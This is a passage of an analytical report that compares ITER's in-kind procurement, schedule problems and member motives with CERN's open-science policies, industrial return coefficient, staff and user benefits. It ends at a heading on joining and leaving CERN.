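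The larger difficulty is making one member's parts fit another's. The port plug in the American arrangement has to hold a European camera system. Russia supplies the equipment for testing port plugs, and Korea makes the openings that plugs of this type fit into. If the camera grows by a few centimetres, engineers working for several governments may have to revise their drawings. ITER's Ina Backbier, quoted in *Sharing the ITER pie*, said these dependencies "make for a very complex technical and organizational work environment".

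A design change can also affect several members at once. When ITER decided to cover the first wall with tungsten instead of beryllium, three members had to change their plans. The credit system gives members a reason to resist such changes, because a change can raise a member's costs without raising the credited value of its part. In 2015, ITER's new management reduced this incentive by creating a reserve fund to pay for late changes to specifications.

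By 2013 ITER was in serious trouble. Its treaty requires an independent management review every two years, and William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, led that year's review. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* quotes the leaked summary: "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control". The team's 11 recommendations included replacing the director-general and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. In the year to August 2013, ITER met 92 percent of the milestones for its most critical components but only 52 percent for all components, according to *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*, from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM.

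The remedies suggest that the reviewers thought the central office was badly run and the project's parts were poorly connected. ITER set out to simplify its bureaucracy and abolish three of its nine directorates, but it also moved to centralise the management of construction. In February 2014 the Council approved reforms to the ITER Organization, the Domestic Agencies and the Council itself, as Fusion Power Associates reported at the time. ITER also formed a joint team with the agencies to improve communication and settle problems.

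The European Commission puts more weight on the design. Some deliveries had slipped by as much as 45 months against the 2010 schedule, and the Commission cites immature and frequently changing designs as a key reason, because nobody had built such a complex machine before. A single company with one budget would have faced the same uncertainty, but it could have changed a drawing without negotiating with seven agencies. In-kind procurement therefore probably made the design problem more expensive, though it did not create it.

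Delay also spreads from one member to the others. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2014 that the expected American cost had grown substantially since 2006. It also found that the US government could not set a reliable budget for its own components, partly because the international schedule was unreliable.

The worst known manufacturing defects came to light in 2022. The edges of the first vacuum vessel sectors did not have the specified shape, which made the sectors hard to weld together. Cooling pipes on the thermal shield had also begun to corrode and crack. ITER had to lift out a sector it had already installed. Korea had made all the sectors delivered by then and also supplies the thermal shield. According to Inspenet, repairs to the sectors and the shield were still on the Council's agenda in 2024.

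These defects are weak evidence against in-kind procurement, since a supplier working for a central buyer could have made the same mistakes. But dividing the vessel between two members makes any error at the edges of a sector more troublesome, because Korean sectors have to fit European ones and the ITER Organization has to join sectors it didn't make.

Both the schedule and the budget have changed substantially. Construction began in 2009, and ITER expected it to take ten years. In 2016 the members adopted a plan for a first plasma in 2025, with no time in reserve. In June 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting experiments with deuterium, a non-radioactive form of hydrogen, in 2035, according to Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024). The new schedule moves operation with tritium from 2035 to 2039. Nuclear Engineering International attributes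 the new schedule to the pandemic as well as technical delays.

An undated ITER magazine article put Europe's contribution to construction at €6.6 billion. The European Court of Auditors' figure of €25.8 billion is almost four times as high, although the two may not cover the same years or use the same prices. Feore notes that the auditors also doubted that the EU could finance its commitments.

Recent progress has been better. In November 2025 the Council said that the project had been somewhat ahead of the new schedule in 2024 and 2025 and spent less than planned, according to the ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). A year later ITER installed the seventh of the machine's nine sectors, and Voltgrid News expects the last two by the middle of 2027, in *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The members were still supplying parts in kind throughout,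 so good management is possible with this method. But the ITER Organization has announced a significant number of redundancies. In Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), representatives of the European staff who work on the project warned in August 2026 that these could affect its delivery.

### Would the members have paid in cash?

Defenders of in-kind procurement usually argue that a cheaper ITER was never an option, because governments would not have sent billions in cash to a construction site in France. Nobody can test this directly, since the members never had to choose between in-kind procurement and a cheaper project funded in cash, but there is good indirect evidence that they care where the money goes. The American agency reports contracts in 46 states and the District of Columbia, which is useful information for members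 of Congress who vote on its budget. In Europe, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament have asked the European agency to address differences in how much work companies from each country get.

CERN's member states pay cash to a laboratory that most of them do not host, so it is doubtful that governments refuse on principle to pay cash for science abroad. But CERN's members are mostly neighbours, while ITER asked rivals such as the United States, Russia and China to fund a technology that each might one day want to sell. For them, work at home was a large part of what they were paying for. If the project fails, a member that contributed components also keeps its factories and trained workers, which leaves it with much more than if it had spent cash elsewhere.

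A member's industry can gain experience by filling a central buyer's orders as well as by making parts that the member contributes in kind. Korean industry made four of the nine vacuum vessel sectors. Korea contributed two of them in kind, and the ITER Organization ordered the other two under a direct contract. Building either pair gave Korean workers the same kind of experience.

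## If CERN publishes its results to everyone, what do its members get for paying?

Article II of CERN's convention opens its results to everyone, so CERN cannot give its members exclusive rights to its discoveries the way ITER can with its licences. Members instead get contracts for their companies, jobs and training for their citizens, and a vote on which machines CERN builds. Their advantage in the research itself is smaller, because about a third of the scientists who use CERN work at institutes in countries that are neither members nor associate members.

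### Why the founders wanted openness

After the atomic bomb, governments kept much of nuclear research secret. Kowarski (1961), who helped plan CERN, describes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* the difficulty this caused the physicists and diplomats involved. Governments were willing to fund atomic energy, but the subject also made them worry about security and prefer to work alone. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, which studies what happens when particles collide at great speed. It was close to atomic energy but outside its most sensitive part, uranium fission, and they hoped that success in it would also help their countries' national programmes.

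So the founders chose a subject in which governments had few secrets to protect, rather than persuading them to share their nuclear secrets. This makes CERN weaker evidence than it might seem that states would accept openness in a field with obvious military uses, such as advanced AI.

Even so, governments kept the security exception described earlier, which limits their duty to help with the exchange of people and of scientific and technical information (Article III of the convention, as published by CERN).

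In 1951 the founders proposed a provisional organisation to plan the laboratory, on a budget of $200,000 to $250,000. To further encourage governments to join, they promised member states alone free use of all the organisation's plans, estimates and drawings. A government could thus get expert designs for an accelerator at little cost, even if the joint laboratory was never built.

### What everyone can use

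CERN has turned the general promise in Article II into three policies, which its *Open Science Policies* dates to 2014, 2020 and 2022. Under the 2014 policy, CERN's authors must publish all their peer-reviewed research articles where anyone can read them for free, normally under a licence that lets others reuse the text if they credit the authors.

The 2020 policy covers data from the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main machine, and divides the data into four levels (CERN, 2020).

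| Level | What it contains | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results | The papers, with supporting data, at the time of publication |
| 2 | Simplified samples for teaching | Selected samples, on a schedule that each experiment sets |
| 3 | Reconstructed data, which computers have turned from detector signals into particle tracks and energies | Part of the data, with releases due to begin within five years of the end of a run, and the full set when the collaboration closes |
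| 4 | Raw detector signals | Small samples at most |

The third level matters most to researchers because they can use it to make their own discoveries. The delay gives the scientists who built the experiment time to make theirs first, and an experiment may withhold data for longer while its own analyses are unfinished. CERN reports that in January 2024 CMS, one of the two largest experiments, finished releasing its proton data from the collider's first run, which had ended about eleven years earlier.

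CERN withholds the raw data because the files are enormous and nobody can interpret them without detailed knowledge of the detector. Individual scientists inside the experiments do not have general access to them either. CERN also warns outside users of the reconstructed data that they will lack the "vast amount of tacit knowledge" the experiments' members have built up over decades. Insiders therefore keep a large advantage even under a generous data policy.

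The 2022 policy combines the earlier ones and adds software and hardware. Under the policy, CERN releases its software as open source "wherever possible". One example is White Rabbit, a system that synchronises clocks on a fibre-optic network to within a billionth of a second. CERN developed it with other institutes and companies for its accelerators. Stock exchanges now use it to timestamp trades, and several countries are building national networks with it.

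CERN makes exceptions for some software. Under its *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017), the laboratory's lawyers and technology-transfer staff recommend an open licence for software that others can build on or that will mostly interest universities. They recommend a proprietary licence if, for example, the software has a specialised use and a company has already shown interest.

An open licence also takes away CERN's control over who uses the software. CERN has a policy of not transferring technology for military purposes, but acknowledges in that policy that it cannot enforce this rule on open-source software. An AI project that published its model weights would have the same problem, with more at stake.

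Everything CERN publishes is a public good, so it gives a state a reason to pay only if CERN could not replace that state's money. Kowarski recalls that around 1950 no single European country seemed willing to pay what it cost to stay at the forefront of high-energy physics. Together the members had a good reason to build CERN, but a small country could have let the others pay and still read the papers.

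The convention removes part of the advantage of joining late, but it doesn't affect states that never join. Under Article VII, a state that joins late must make a special contribution towards what the other members have already spent on buildings and machines, and CERN uses the money to reduce those members' payments.

### Contracts for members' companies

The most tangible members-only benefit is the right to sell to CERN. In a presentation for industry, CERN (2024) listed "Tenders open to Member States only" among the principles of its procurement rules. Companies from associate members can also bid until their country reaches an annual ceiling. According to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*, CERN spent CHF 633 million on purchases that year, including money from the experiments and other outside sources.

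CERN does not promise each member a particular contract, as ITER does. It measures how the work has fallen and then favours countries that have received too little. The measure is the industrial return coefficient:

*r* = (the state's share of CERN's purchases) ÷ (the state's share of CERN's budget)

CERN calculates this coefficient over four years and leaves out electricity and other utilities, orders below CHF 2,000, purchases from non-members and anything that outside funds pay for. Long-term services on its site, such as cleaning and maintenance, have a separate coefficient. For supplies, a member with a coefficient of at least 1 is "well balanced", and one below 0.4 is "very poorly balanced".

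A well-balanced member does not get its money back. Suppose a state pays CHF 50 million, or 5 percent of a CHF 1 billion budget, and CERN buys CHF 300 million of supplies that count towards the coefficient. If the state's companies sell CERN CHF 15 million of those supplies, their share is also 5 percent and the coefficient is exactly 1. The state has paid CHF 50 million, while its companies have received CHF 15 million and must spend most of that on making the goods. Contracts could justify the contribution only if the companies also gained something lasting from the work.

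CERN has two main ways of steering contracts towards poorly balanced members. One is the alignment rule. When a company from a well-balanced state makes the lowest bid, CERN may offer the contract to a bidder from a poorly balanced state if that bidder agrees to match the price. The second company's original bid may be no more than 20 percent higher, according to a presentation for Estonian companies (Pierlot, 2021). A joint bid by companies from several countries counts as coming from a poorly balanced state if at least 40 percent of its value does.

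The other way is limited tendering, in which only the 12 states with the lowest returns may take part. For the year from March 2026, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists these as nine full members, including the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden, and three associate members.

Spreading the work this way is much cheaper than ITER's method, because under the alignment rule the winner matches the lowest price and nobody has to build a second production line just to give another country one. The rule may still discourage companies in well-balanced states from preparing careful bids, since a rival can take the contract at the same price.

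CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) shows that the number of very poorly balanced states fell from nine in 2021 to two in 2025 (Norway and Israel). But only seven of the 25 full members are well balanced for supplies: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Germany and the United Kingdom, the two largest contributors, are not among them.

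CERN cannot raise every member's coefficient above 1, because the coefficients compare shares of the same total. If one member gets more than its share, another must get less. Many households could enjoy the swimming pool in the earlier example at once, but members have to compete for contracts, and a member whose companies usually lose gets little from the right to bid.

Some of the benefit also goes to countries that don't belong to CERN. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO, 2025) traced the supply chains behind CERN's purchases from 1999 to 2024. Companies in member, associate and observer states won 98 percent of the contracts, but 13 percent of the value added arose in other countries, especially China. A European company may win an order and then buy many of the components from Asia.

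### What suppliers learn

Many suppliers say they learn from working for CERN. In 2024 its procurement service surveyed 1,569 companies to which it had paid more than CHF 50,000 during the previous two years, and 502 replied. Rosemberg, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the socio-economic benefits of CERN activities*, report the answers:

| Effect of working with CERN | Share of suppliers reporting it |
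|---|---|
| Higher sales | 73% |
| Better technical expertise | 72% |
| Improved products or services | 66% |
| Access to new markets | 54% |
| New products | 48% |
| More staff | 26% |

Satisfied companies may have been more likely to reply, and suppliers hoping for another order had a reason to answer favorably. The survey also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these companies would have developed new products anyway.

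Rosemberg and colleagues, of the consultancies Technopolis and CSIL, therefore also compared suppliers with similar companies that had not worked for CERN, to estimate how the suppliers would have developed without it. They took 815 companies that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 and had published enough accounts. They matched these with companies of the same type, country and narrow line of business that had been about the same size in the year before the first order.

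Within five years of the first order, suppliers' turnover was on average 14 percent higher than the estimate, and their employment was 13 percent higher. Their stock of patents was 15 percent larger, and their intangible assets, which include software and capitalised product development costs, were 63 percent larger. The intangible assets grew within a year, while the patents took about four. One would expect this order if companies first invested in learning to meet CERN's requirements and later turned what they had learned into inventions.

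The same pattern could also appear if CERN attracted companies that were already about to grow. Companies decide whether to bid, and CERN chooses among those that do. A company that has just developed a promising sensor is more likely than others to bid and to be chosen, and it might have expanded as quickly without CERN. Economists call this self-selection. Matching companies by country, trade and size only partly corrects for it, because companies alike in all three can still have very different prospects.

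The size of the orders is another reason for caution. A company could enter the sample with a single order of just over CHF 10,000, which is too small to make much difference to most businesses. If many of the 815 companies had only small orders, it would be hard to attribute an average gain of 14 percent in turnover to CERN.

A better test would compare companies that won a contract with those that narrowly lost it, since both groups wanted the work and could do it. The alignment rule could help, because under it the lowest bidder sometimes loses a contract for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. For now, it seems likely that CERN's suppliers gain something, but the published percentages may well be too high.

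Part of the gain comes from CERN's name. Suppliers said in the survey that a CERN contract was a powerful reference, and Rosemberg and colleagues conclude that this reputation opened new markets more than new skills did. B&S International, a French company that has worked on CERN's site since 1978, says the experience helped it win other clients, including ITER. Advafab, a Finnish maker of radiation sensors, became a supplier in 2016 and reports revenue growth of 270 percent in a decade.

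These benefits depend on winning contracts, so they are spread as unevenly as the contracts. At ITER every member has the chance to build something difficult, even if it has never done so before. At CERN a country whose companies cannot yet compete may pay for years without its industry learning much.

Estimates for whole economies are less helpful. According to the WIFO model, CERN's purchases generate about CHF 680 million of value added a year, including business for the suppliers' own suppliers and spending by all their employees. But governments would also have generated value added by spending the money on railways or hospitals, so the figure does not measure what members gain by choosing CERN.

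### Patents and confidential know-how

Kowarski's account, which CERN published as a report in 1961, carries a notice that CERN claims no property rights in any invention the report describes. Research institutes, manufacturers and others could use such inventions free of charge. CERN reserved only the right to oppose anyone who tried to patent them.

CERN now patents some of its inventions under its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020). The policy applies when CERN passes technology to industry or to research outside particle physics. Staff disclose a promising invention to CERN's technology-transfer experts before making it public, and the experts decide within four weeks whether to seek a patent. They seek one only if the invention could sell and a patent would make companies more willing to adopt it.

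A patent can help spread an invention because a company may not spend millions developing a product that rivals can copy at once. In such cases CERN may grant an exclusive licence. The company keeps the exclusivity only if it brings the technology to market, and CERN can always use the invention in its own research free of charge.

CERN also keeps some know-how confidential. Its staff need a non-disclosure agreement before discussing an invention that CERN may patent or sharing know-how that patents can't protect. According to Rosemberg and colleagues, CERN has signed more than 160 non-disclosure and similar agreements since 2019.

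This is compatible with a narrow reading of Article II, which requires CERN to publish the results of its "experimental and theoretical work". Those results need not include every technique its engineers use to build a magnet. Rosemberg and colleagues observe that people have come to count know-how and technology as results too. On that broader reading, CERN still meets its duty in most cases, but it takes longer to do so and sometimes asks for payment.

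CERN's policy gives preference to companies established in member states. CERN also promotes its technologies across all member states and has agreements with business incubators in some of them. It will not do research or consultancy for a paying client if a company in a member state can already do the work.

The preference is probably worth little to most members. CERN earned CHF 26.1 million from its intellectual property between 2007 and 2024, or about CHF 1.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of its budget. The income is low partly because CERN chooses to put spreading a technology ahead of revenue when the two conflict.

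Companies earn more from CERN's technology than CERN does. Rosemberg and colleagues estimate the companies' sales from it at a minimum of CHF 72.5 million a year. They assume that companies pay CERN 2 percent of these sales, the royalty in its programme for start-ups. If the average were 4 percent, the estimate would fall by half. The preference has no effect on what CERN releases as open source, because a company in China or the United States can download it on the same terms as a company in Italy.

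### Jobs, training and votes

CERN generally reserves its staff posts and fellowships for citizens of member and associate member states. In 2025 it advertised 213 vacancies and received applications from 21,255 people. It had 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff on its budget, 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 258 doctoral students of its own.

Jobs are one of the few ways CERN can give members tacit know-how. More than three quarters of the staff work in engineering and technical roles, where they learn to design, build and run accelerators. About a third of the staff are on limited-duration contracts, and fellows and students also leave after a few years, so trained people steadily move into other jobs.

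Employers seem to value experience at CERN. Rosemberg and colleagues cite an estimate that early-career researchers who trained on a CERN project for an average of 3.4 years earned 7 percent more a year as a result. In their own survey, former CERN personnel put the advantage at about 4 percent. That survey went to more than 10,000 people, but only 982 replied, and fewer than half of those answered the question about pay.

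The skills people gain at CERN benefit them first. A member state benefits if its citizens come home or work for its companies, but those citizens are free to take their skills elsewhere. Of the current and former personnel in CERN's alumni network, 26 percent work in research or education and 23 percent in computing.

Members influence CERN's research by voting in its Council, which approves programmes and budgets and appoints the Director-General. Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's. A state that falls more than about two years behind on its payments loses its vote unless the other members make an exception.

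Votes are especially valuable when CERN is choosing its next large machine. In 2025 it completed a feasibility study for the Future Circular Collider, a much larger successor to the LHC, and Europe's particle physicists recommended a version that would collide electrons with positrons. Two thirds of all member states must approve a new programme of this kind. Governments can influence CERN only through such collective decisions, because Article VI forbids its staff to take instructions from any government.

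### What scientists can use without their state joining

A scientist does not need to come from a member state to work on a CERN experiment. CERN (2025) counted its users at the end of 2024 by the country of their home institute:

| Status of the country | Users |
|---|---|
| Members | 7,704 |
| Associate members | 602 |
| Observers (the United States and Japan) | 2,330 |
| Other countries with cooperation agreements | 1,770 |

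The United States had 2,101 users, more than any member state. Italy, the member with the most, had 1,657.

These scientists take part through the collaborations, the large groups of institutes that run experiments such as CMS and ATLAS. The institutes help build and pay for the detectors. CERN's procurement service buys many of the sensors and chips for the current upgrades, but the collaborations provide most of the money.

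Access to new data depends on belonging to an experiment's collaboration, not on whether one's government belongs to CERN. An American physicist who works on CMS can analyse its data years before a German physicist outside the collaboration, although Germany is a CERN member state and the United States is not. The American also picks up the tacit knowledge that CERN says outsiders lack. So the two scientific advantages that remain under CERN's open data policy, early access and tacit knowledge, go to participating institutes, whether or not they are in member states.

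Much of the training is also open to students from non-member countries. In 2025 almost 3,700 doctoral students were working on CERN's experiments, about 14 times as many as CERN had in its own doctoral programme. A university in a non-member country can send its students to an experiment it has joined, where they learn beside students from the member states.

Non-members probably find it harder to learn how to build and run the accelerators, because CERN's own staff do most of that work. They also have no vote on decisions that affect their research. If the Council chose to close a machine, American scientists would lose their experiments on it, and their government could only try to persuade the members to keep it open.

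## Do states join, stay or return for the sake of know-how?

Know-how was probably a strong reason for China, South Korea and India to join ITER, since they had less experience of building fusion machines than the founding members. It has been a weaker reason for the United States to stay, and it was not enough to persuade Britain to return. Governments deciding whether to belong to CERN, whose results anyone can read, have argued mainly about cost, contracts and reputation.

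Official reasons are a poor guide on their own, because a government that has to justify a large payment will name the benefits that sound best. Few ministers would announce that their country was joining for prestige. What a government bargained for and did with its membership is often better evidence of its motives.

### China, South Korea and India join ITER

China entered the ITER negotiations in February 2003. Its delegation said that China, as the largest developing country, greatly needed alternatives to fossil fuels, according to the European Commission's *State of progress of the negotiations concerning the ITER international nuclear fusion* (2003). Other members gave similar reasons, but the need for energy cannot fully explain why a country would pay to join, since non-members can also use ITER's published results.

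A leading Chinese plasma physicist was more specific, telling the news agency Xinhua anonymously on 30 June 2005 that members were "entitled to share all top-notch know-how". The physicist added that the ultimate goal was for China to build experimental reactors by its own efforts (edu.cn's *China to Build Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2005)). When the members signed the treaty the following year, China's patent office published the news under the headline *7 Parties are entitled to intellectual property on equal footing*.

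Prestige also mattered. *“人造太阳”的中国力量* (陈 [Chen], 2020), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes Xu Guanhua, science minister during the negotiations, as recalling that joining ITER showed the world that China was responsible and capable, and that China should not miss its chance to enter the international high-tech club. The club had kept China out until 2001, partly for ideological reasons but mainly because Chinese research was not yet good enough. Its members became more welcoming after the United States left and they needed others to share the cost.

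China's choice of work is better evidence that it wanted to learn. Luo Delong, who took part in the negotiations and later ran China's ITER office, told Chen that the team wanted the superconducting components most, because they were central to the machine. Nobody on the team was sure that China could make them. A government that cared only about contracts would have asked for work its factories could already do.

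South Korea asked to join ITER in May 2003. When the members were about to sign the treaty in 2006, South Korea's science ministry said the country was "securing a foothold in core thermonuclear power technologies", according to IndustryWeek's *Consortium Set To Sign Pact On ITER Nuclear Project* (2006). In *국제핵융합실험로* (2012; the title is the Korean name for ITER), a Korean electrical industry magazine said the expected benefits included acquiring the engineering design skills that the leading countries had built up over 20 years and gaining higher international standing.

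The magazine also cites a study for the government's 2005 fusion plan. The study forecast that Asia would one day need about 200 fusion power plants, worth at least 800 trillion won, and Korea hoped to win 300 trillion won of that business. The forecast was highly speculative, since nobody had built a fusion power plant, but it explains why Korea wanted to learn reactor design and not just sell parts to ITER.

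The contracts have been a much more certain reward. By June 2025 Korean companies had won orders worth 967 billion won from the ITER Organization and other members, according to The Asia Business Daily. That is about a third of one percent of the sales Korea had hoped to make from power plants.

India became ITER's seventh member on 6 December 2005. The Embassy of India's *India's participation in International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) Project* (2005) mentions the country's enormous energy needs, but also calls its admission an acknowledgement of India as "a responsible nuclear state". This recognition was valuable to a government that had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

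Frontline's *A nuclear leap* (2006) argues that the main benefit of joining ITER would be to give Indian scientists and engineers hands-on experience of a large reactor. However, India joined so late that the other members had already divided up most of the components. Indian companies could make magnets, but no magnet work seemed to be left, and India's negotiators expected to have to accept water-cooling systems as part of the package. India joined anyway, so it must have valued other work, access to the whole project or the recognition enough to make up for this.

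### Reasons that governments did not give

The United States had at first opposed India's entry, apparently because of concerns about nuclear proliferation. Frontline argues that the real issue was where to build ITER. The European Union, Russia and China wanted the French site, while the United States, Japan and Korea wanted a Japanese one. The Americans feared that India would side with France. The United States supported Japan's site because it wanted Japanese backing to host a large particle collider.

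American opposition ended in July 2005, when President Bush promised Prime Minister Singh that he would consult the other members about India as part of a wider nuclear agreement. *U.S. Supports Indian Involvement in international thermonuclear experimental reactor (ITER) Project* (2005) called US support "instrumental". Frontline gives more credit to preparations that India and the EU had made since 2004. On either account, India's admission depended on diplomacy as well as on what India could contribute to fusion.

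The argument over ITER's site also shows how much members cared about contracts and jobs. It lasted for a year and a half after a ministerial meeting in December 2003 ended in deadlock. All the members would have the same rights to ITER's inventions wherever it was built, so they must have been fighting over something else. Japan eventually gave up its site and received 20 percent of the industrial contracts and 20 percent of the research posts in return for a contribution of 10 percent. The posts would bring Japan some tacit know-how, but nobody had to offer it better licences.

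### What China did with its experience, and whether ITER helps rivals

China's best-known fusion machine, EAST, is weak evidence that ITER helped China's own programme. Chinese scientists already expected to finish EAST in late 2005, before the members signed the ITER treaty. The superconducting wire that China later made for ITER is better evidence.

Western Superconducting, one of the three newcomers that made niobium-tin wire for ITER, could at first draw only 100 or 200 metres before the wire broke. Luo suggested that the company buy foreign wire as a reserve. If its own wire was not ready in time, it would have to use the foreign wire for ITER's qualification tests and then for production. Under this threat the company solved the problem in ten months and could soon draw more than a kilometre without a break. It has since qualified to supply Siemens with superconducting wire for medical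 scanners.

China also gained experience by working for other members and for ITER itself. A research institute in Hefei spent six years making one of the largest magnets, a poloidal field coil that was Europe's responsibility. Chinese and French companies then jointly won a contract to install the core of the machine. Installing the core was especially valuable because the Chinese companies learned how parts from different members fit together, which no member could learn by making its own parts.

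The number of Chinese staff at ITER has grown. *China to Accelerate Training of Fusion Personnel* (2011) reports that there were only 21 in 2011, about 5 percent of the scientists, while China was paying 10 percent of the project's costs. The ministry responded with a plan to train 2,000 fusion specialists in ten years. By the end of 2024, ITER employed 97 people from China. Chen also reports that more than 3,400 scientists and 2,700 graduate students had taken part in related research in China by the end of 2016.

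Chinese officials expected these people to design the country's next reactors, including the proposed China Fusion Engineering Test Reactor. The Hefei institute has also been building a smaller machine, BEST, to burn the same fuel as ITER. Experience with ITER's magnets seems very likely to have helped, although China has also invested heavily in fusion at home and might have learned much of this without ITER.

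One complaint about ITER's openness is that it helps members catch up with the countries that taught them. China said early on that it wanted to build its own reactors, and it has irrevocable licences to use other members' project inventions in its public research. If China sells the first fusion power plants, the United States and Europe will have helped to train their main competitor.

The wire makes this complaint less convincing. Western Superconducting mostly taught itself, and ITER kept the production data of the company's older rivals confidential. ITER gave the company a large order, an exact specification and a deadline. The other members had agreed to give China such work because they wanted it to share the cost. Keeping China out of the database of inventions would have changed little, and the other members would have had to pay more if they had kept it out of manufacturing.

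China had a similar worry. Luo told Chen that unless China used ITER to train its own scientists, it would be making wedding clothes for somebody else, a Chinese expression for doing work that benefits others.

### Why the United States left, came back and is now reconsidering

The United States helped start ITER in the 1980s but stopped collaborating in 1998. American scientists doubted that the design would reach ignition, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot, and politicians objected to the cost. The government preferred to invest in a machine at home. The remaining partners then redesigned ITER and cut its direct capital cost by about half, as Frontline explains.

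President Bush announced the US return to ITER on 30 January 2003. The White House's *ITER* (2003) gives clean energy and energy security as the reasons, and Bush hoped that fusion would be commercially available by the middle of the century. Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003) credits advice from the fusion community and the National Research Council, and months of lobbying by Ray Orbach of the Department of Energy. The fall in price probably mattered too, because a share now cost much less, while the licences ITER could offer were worth no more than before.

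Congress remained doubtful. In November 2005 Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the House Committee on Science, threatened to do everything possible to kill ITER unless the government cut its domestic fusion programme to pay for it. About eight years later, when ITER was in serious trouble, the Senate Appropriations Committee tried to pull the United States out. By 2023 ITER was well into construction, and Congress put no new pressure on it despite further manufacturing errors, according to the American Institute of Physics.

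In December 2018 a committee of the US National Academies advised the country to stay in ITER. It also recommended a national programme leading to a compact pilot power plant, according to the National Academies' *To Benefit From its Investments in Fusion Energy* (2018). NucNet reports that the committee warned that leaving could isolate American scientists, and argued that the country received the full benefit of ITER's technology for a fraction of the cost. *Project History*, from the American project office US ITER, gives this argument as a slogan, "~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science".

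The slogan is exaggerated in two ways. Members do not receive suppliers' older trade secrets or much of the tacit know-how. The United States would also get the published science free even if it were not a member, so the 9 percent buys only the other benefits of membership, such as licences, contracts, staff posts and a say in the experiments.

The government's cost estimate for the share has also risen, from between $1.45 billion and $2.2 billion in 2008 to $6.5 billion now, according to the Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Congress had provided about half of the $6.5 billion by the 2026 financial year.

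The Department of Energy is now reassessing how ITER fits into American fusion strategy. It first announced this in its *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, where it also wrote that it was deciding how to work with "allies and industry". The two budget documents show how its priorities have changed:

| Financial year | ITER ($ million) | Partnerships with private fusion companies ($ million) |
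|---|---|---|
| 2025, approved | 200.0 | 71.2 |
| 2026, requested | 77.5 | 130.0 |
| 2026, approved | 170.7 | 100.0 |
| 2027, requested | 77.5 | 135.0 |

Congress gave ITER more than twice what the department had requested for 2026. The department then repeated its lower request for 2027, with no cash contribution to the ITER Organization. It still valued access to the experiment and ITER's contribution to American suppliers, and it acknowledged that ITER shares design information with private companies. The budget documents do not give the risk of helping rivals as a reason for the cut.

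Private companies have probably given the United States a better alternative to ITER than it had in 2003, when a country that wanted to study a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion had few other places to go. The government can now pay American companies to work directly on power plants, while ITER does not expect to start its main experiments until the late 2030s. ITER's know-how may not be worth much if it arrives after a competitor has built a plant.

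The United States' continued membership in ITER is weak evidence of how much it values know-how. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, so the country would remain legally liable for most of the bill. A government can also reduce its commitment without leaving, by paying late or asking Congress for less money.

### Britain stays out and Switzerland returns

Britain and Switzerland both lost access to ITER because of their wider relations with the EU, and they made opposite choices when they later had the chance to return.

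Britain had taken part in ITER through Euratom, which it left together with the EU on 31 January 2020. An agreement in December 2020 was supposed to keep it in the project, and the ITER Organization announced that its participation would continue. But Britain could take part only through Fusion for Energy, as the agency explained in *Post Brexit*. The arrangement still needed ratification, and the two sides never completed it.

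On 7 September 2023 the British government decided to rejoin Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, but to stay out of Euratom for good, according to the ITER Organization's *Post-Euratom UK "open" to collaboration with EU and ITER* (2023). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the government had concluded that British industry's long absence from Euratom and ITER "cannot be reversed". Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) similarly attributes the decision to Britain having missed too many large construction contracts.

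Britain could still have joined ITER late and received its know-how, through licences and documents, without having made any of the parts. Its decision not to join suggests that know-how was not the main attraction. But Britain may have considered the licences and documents less useful than most countries would, because it had decades of fusion experience and had hosted JET, Europe's largest tokamak. It was also planning its own prototype power plant.

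Britain still wanted some connection with ITER, but apparently not enough to accept full participation. *EU rebuffs UK attempt to continue collaborating on nuclear fusion experiment*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Britain asked for an outside partnership like Australia's and that the EU replied that Britain must also join a Euratom research scheme. It also says the government had left Euratom because it thought the programme was poor value for money.

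Instead, Britain has made agreements with individual ITER members. In June 2026 the UK Atomic Energy Authority strengthened its partnership with QST, a Japanese research agency, according to the UK government's *UK Japan fusion partnership strengthened by UKAEA and QST* (2026). In September the authority signed a declaration of intent with the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, according to World Nuclear News' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026). These agreements give Britain access to experts in two ITER members but do not make it a member or entitle its companies to ITER's archive. EU institutions have invited Britain to join the European fusion programmes, including ITER, from 2028.

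Switzerland took part in ITER through Fusion for Energy until the end of 2020. Its participation ended because the EU excluded it from the new research programmes during a dispute over their wider relationship, not because Switzerland had decided that ITER was poor value. On 10 November 2025 the two sides signed an agreement that restored its participation from January 2026.

Swiss citizens can again apply for staff posts and internships, Swiss companies can bid for contracts, and Swiss institutions can sign agreements with ITER, according to the ITER Organization's *Switzerland rejoins ITER* (2025). The announcement does not mention licences. The Swiss return is not yet fully secure, because the two governments are applying the agreement before ratifying the larger package it belongs to, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland provisionally signs agreement on EU programmes*.

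The Swiss decision casts some doubt on Britain's official reason. Switzerland returned after five years away, while Britain decided after less than three that the damage was irreversible. Britain's larger home programme and its doubts about the cost probably mattered more than the length of its absence. Switzerland gained access to several European research programmes at the same time, so its return does not prove that it would have paid for ITER alone.

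### Joining and leaving CERN

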